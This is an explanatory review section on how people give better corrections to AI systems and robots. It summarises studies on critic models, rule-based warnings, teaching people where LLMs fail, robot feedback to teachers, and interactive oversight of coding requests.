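Wen and colleagues also tested labels of more ordinary quality. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, with one person judging each pair. A model trained on these choices did substantially worse than one trained on labels it had generated itself. The researchers' software produces such labels by searching for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other.

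The method failed when the right answer depended on one person's taste. The researchers invented someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and the model's own labels matched this preference no better than guessing. A model has no way to discover such a preference without a teacher. A few corrections might be enough, though, because the model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun.

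A model can learn the wrong concept even when the goal is to teach it to judge truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use no labels or use labels only for easy examples. When asked to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. On maths problems, accuracy fell when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, such as harmless computer commands with few or no malicious ones, and when some questions had no definite answer. Combining methods helped only partly.

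Canavan and colleagues used language models from 2024. Newer models may represent truth more clearly, but they may also better represent what people believe. If so, they could be more likely to learn "what this person thinks is true" from a human teacher's wrong labels than from a small model's.

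## What helps people give better corrections?

An AI system that copies the mistakes in human corrections does less harm when people make fewer of them. Most of the aids researchers have tested help with only one step of a correction. For instance, a tool that points out errors doesn't necessarily help people fix them, and a good fix for one case may be wrong for others.

### Pointing out possible errors

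In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to critique code. These models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

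Suppose a critic raises a reviewer's hit rate from 60% to 80% and their false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the reviewer now catches 80 errors instead of 60, but also objects to 90 correct answers instead of 45. This may be worthwhile if someone examines each objection before changing anything. If the objections go straight into training data, more than half of them will train the model to treat a correct answer as wrong.

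A warning can also come from simple rules instead of a language model. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo tested this with 21 health professionals and students, including nine therapists with experience in stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth and judged the quality of the movement, first alone and then with an AI's assessment, which was right in 10 of every 14 cases. In half of the cases, the screen also showed the results of three rules, each comparing one measurement of the movement with fixed thresholds, and flagged where they contradicted the AI.

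| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers that people overrode (hit rate) | 42% | 62% |
| Right AI answers that people overrode (false-alarm rate) | 12% | 5% |
| Final answers that were right | 70% | 82% |

The warnings raised d′ from about 1.0 to about 2.0, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just objecting more often. They did slightly worse than the AI's 71% without warnings and clearly better with them.

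The warnings also seem to have helped people choose the right replacement. When participants overrode a wrong answer, their own answer was right just under 60% of the time without warnings and about 80% of the time with them. The rules' verdicts may have suggested the right answer.

The warnings worked because the rules provided evidence beyond the AI's own confidence. Disagreement with the rules scored 0.64 on a measure of how well a signal identifies the AI's errors, where 1 is perfect, while measures of the AI's confidence scored 0.46 to 0.49. A developer needs a second source of evidence like this, which may not exist for open-ended tasks.

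### Teaching people where an AI fails

People can also be taught in advance which kinds of question an AI tends to get wrong. When Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023, people got better at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked into why this kind of teaching can fail.

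One possibility was that language models have no failure patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues measured a pattern in two ways:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern / all its errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit it

One study looked for patterns in models' errors with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one answer in three wrong. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so someone who had learned GPT-4o's pattern would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten of its errors.

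Another possibility was that people had learned inaccurate descriptions of the patterns. The 2023 method for automatically finding patterns scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well its descriptions matched known ones. Asking a language model to describe what the errors had in common usually worked better, though scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.5.

Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the 2023 study had measured the wrong thing. They gave 20 people the same exam questions and pattern descriptions, but asked only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the AI would be wrong. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends because online workers in a pilot had often misunderstood the task. The study had no comparison group without the lesson, so some of the improvement could have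 come from seeing the same questions twice.

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better answers, and this study didn't test whether they did. An AI with an error ratio of 0.5 is still right two thirds of the time, but someone who rightly distrusts it and has to guess among four options will be right only a quarter of the time.

The participants also overgeneralized. Their predictions got worse for questions about machine learning (from 50% right to 8%) and moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%), apparently because they applied descriptions that didn't fit. A list of failure patterns may therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to check than which to reject.

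### Showing what the learner expects

Someone who has noticed an error can choose a better correction if they know what the learner currently expects. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this with a tidying task in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*. Objects lay in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The teacher picked an object, and the learner could indicate which bin it expected before the object moved there.

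In an online experiment, 87 people taught a virtual learner, first without seeing its guesses and then with them. The effect depended on what was wrong with the learner:

- A learner that started with a strong expectation that everything went in the nearest bin learned better when people saw its guesses, because they gave it more examples from the outer ring.
- A learner with no expectations did equally well either way.
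- A learner with no information about shape did worse when people saw its guesses.

The third learner could never have learned the outer-ring rule. Its teachers saw it guess wrong and kept giving it more examples of that rule, which probably distorted what it could learn. But the teachers also got a more accurate idea of how little it understood, which would help them decide to stop teaching and ask for a better learner.

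Huang and colleagues then had 17 students teach a real robot that looked towards the bin it predicted for each object. Nine realized what the gaze meant. Others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. Only the nine who understood taught better with the gaze than without it. Everyone had the gaze in their second session, so practice alone would probably have helped both groups. Hardly anyone noticed that the robot turned its head more slowly when it was less certain.

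A teacher sees only how a learner handles the cases the teacher happens to pick. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to remove unhealthy plants from any position in a tray. The teacher sees a few attempts and has to guess from them how the robot would do everywhere else. A teacher who is too optimistic stops before the demonstrations cover the whole tray, while one who is too pessimistic demonstrates what the robot can already do.

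It therefore matters which attempts the teacher sees. People who trained image classifiers on their phones, for example, rarely tested difficult cases, so they had little reason to change how they taught. In two experiments with 30 and 36 novices, Sena and Howard found that feedback on their teaching made novices about 169% to 180% more efficient than teachers without guidance.

### When the robot names the gap

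A robot can also tell the teacher what it is unsure of. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and her path sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes farther away. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

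Their model of how people demonstrate makes the ambiguity explicit:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + ...)

Each φ is a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θ is how much the feature matters to the person, and β is how much attention they paid to it. The demonstrations depend only on the product θβ, so if β is close to zero, any value of θ fits them equally well.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations that do or don't take the feature into account. Then it names the feature the person probably overlooked, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high β and the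 others a low one.

Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried three versions on a real arm. In the first, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In the second, it first carried out the movement it currently rated best. In the third, it named the feature, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. Participants knew all four goals of the task from the start.

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Average change in performance |
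|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current best movement | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure of | +0.021 |

These changes are on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best, so even the improvement was small. The improvement also depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues removed the special weighting, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than the other versions. When they applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

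A likely reason is that people who concentrated on the named feature were less careful about the others. A robot that treats such a demonstration as a complete example learns that the other features matter less. The explanation helped partly because the robot then knew which feature the person was focusing on. Without an explanation, the robot has no good basis for deciding how much weight to give each feature, and people who watched its current best movement often misjudged which feature was the problem.

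Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred to watch said it gave them a specific movement to correct. A robot could do both, but the study didn't test the combination.

### Previewing the effects of a change

People might avoid overgeneralizing if they could see a correction's effects before making it. Lee and Teo tested this in the second part of their study. The same 21 participants adjusted the rules for judging movements, for example by changing a threshold, and the software combined the adjusted rules with the AI's own prediction.

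In both versions, participants saw how a change was likely to affect performance before they accepted it. In one version, they also saw a map of how the patients' movements would shift relative to one another and to the centre of each quality grade. The table shows how much the accepted changes improved performance over the original model.

| | Performance preview only | With the map as well |
|---|---|---|
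| Changes applied to the patient they were made for | +11.5% | +36.4% |
| Changes pooled across patients | +2.4% | −5.1% |

With the map, both therapists and novices made corrections that worked much better for the patient they were viewing but worse for other patients. A more detailed view of one patient may encourage people to fit the rule more closely to that patient. A threshold that suits someone who leans forward to compensate for a stiff shoulder, for example, may be wrong for someone who leans for another reason.

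People who removed words from a movie-review classifier also improved the score they could see without improving results on new reviews. The remedy for both problems is to test a change on examples that the person who made it hasn't seen. Until the change passes, the software can apply it only to the patient it was made for, as RuleEdit did by default. Systems like MEMO, which turn spoken corrections into general rules, need the same kind of test.

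### What the timing of a correction reveals

A learner can also get more information from the corrections people already give. When someone grabs a robot's arm, the timing is a clue to what they want. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied this using 3,585 corrections from 120 people who had watched a robot arm put shapes into holes.

They first trained a model to predict when people step in, based on seven features of the robot's movement, such as how directly it heads for the goal. They then combined the timing with the place where the person took hold of the arm and the direction of the first push:

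P(goal | timing, push) ∝ P(timing | goal)^0.8 × P(push | goal)^0.2

Suppose the start of a push fits two holes equally well, but people who want the left hole step in at this moment three times as often as people who want the right one. The odds that the person wants the left hole are then 3^0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, before they finish the push.

For corrections that began in the first 90% of the movement, combining timing with the push gave a better estimate of the goal than either alone. When the researchers included later corrections, the push alone did better, because people often took hold of the arm when it was already near the right hole. Timing also added nothing once people had let go, since they usually let go very close to the goal.

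Timing could therefore help a robot respond sooner, but there is no evidence yet that it helps a lesson carry over to new tasks. The researchers analyzed old recordings, and no robot has used the method while learning from a person. The method might be more useful in tasks where the end of a correction doesn't make the goal obvious.

### Breaking a large request into small choices

Someone who asks an AI to build a website may be unable to judge the finished code, or even to say in advance everything they want. By the time they see a problem, a lot of work may depend on the mistake. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, try to get people's corrections earlier:

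1. The user makes a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. A language model divides the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as how the site should display recipes.
3. For each topic, the user chooses between options or ranks them. They can also answer that they don't care or don't know.
4. The model summarizes the user's preferences and revises the remaining topics to fit.
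5. When no topics are left, the model writes a detailed description of the website for a programmer or coding agent to follow.

The researchers tested this on 37 projects based on real websites. Another language model played a non-expert user who had a full list of requirements in mind. The score is the share of these requirements that the final description met.

| Model writing the description | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
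|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Small choices helped every model, but how much depended heavily on the model and the comparison. The reported 54% improvement is for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with ordinary conversation, which did worse than asking the user nothing. Compared with the coding tool, the improvement was about 19% for Gemini, 39% for GPT-5 and only 4% for Claude.

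Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten projects. The descriptions met more of the requirements as this person answered more questions. However, real users may be less patient than simulated ones and less sure of what they want. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes later questions.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model to ask better questions, with a penalty whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". Training covered only two of the five parts of each description. On the other three, the average score fell from 0.500 to 0.487 in one setup and rose from 0.606 to 0.614 in another, so there is little sign that the training generalized. Adding a reward based on the actual requirements raised the scores to 0.518 and 0.640, but that reward requires someone who already knows what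 the user wants, which is what the questions are supposed to find out.

### Handing the correction to an AI

AI systems can also take over the search for a fix. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten target failures. The AI systems' best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers on seven of the ten. Anthropic cautions that this was not a direct comparison, so the result doesn't show that the AI systems were better researchers.

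These systems worked on failures that were already known. Someone still has to notice a new failure, decide what the right behaviour would be, and check that the fix hasn't changed anything else. Mistakes in those decisions can do more harm when fixes are faster to find, because an AI that is good at removing a behaviour can also remove a correct one.
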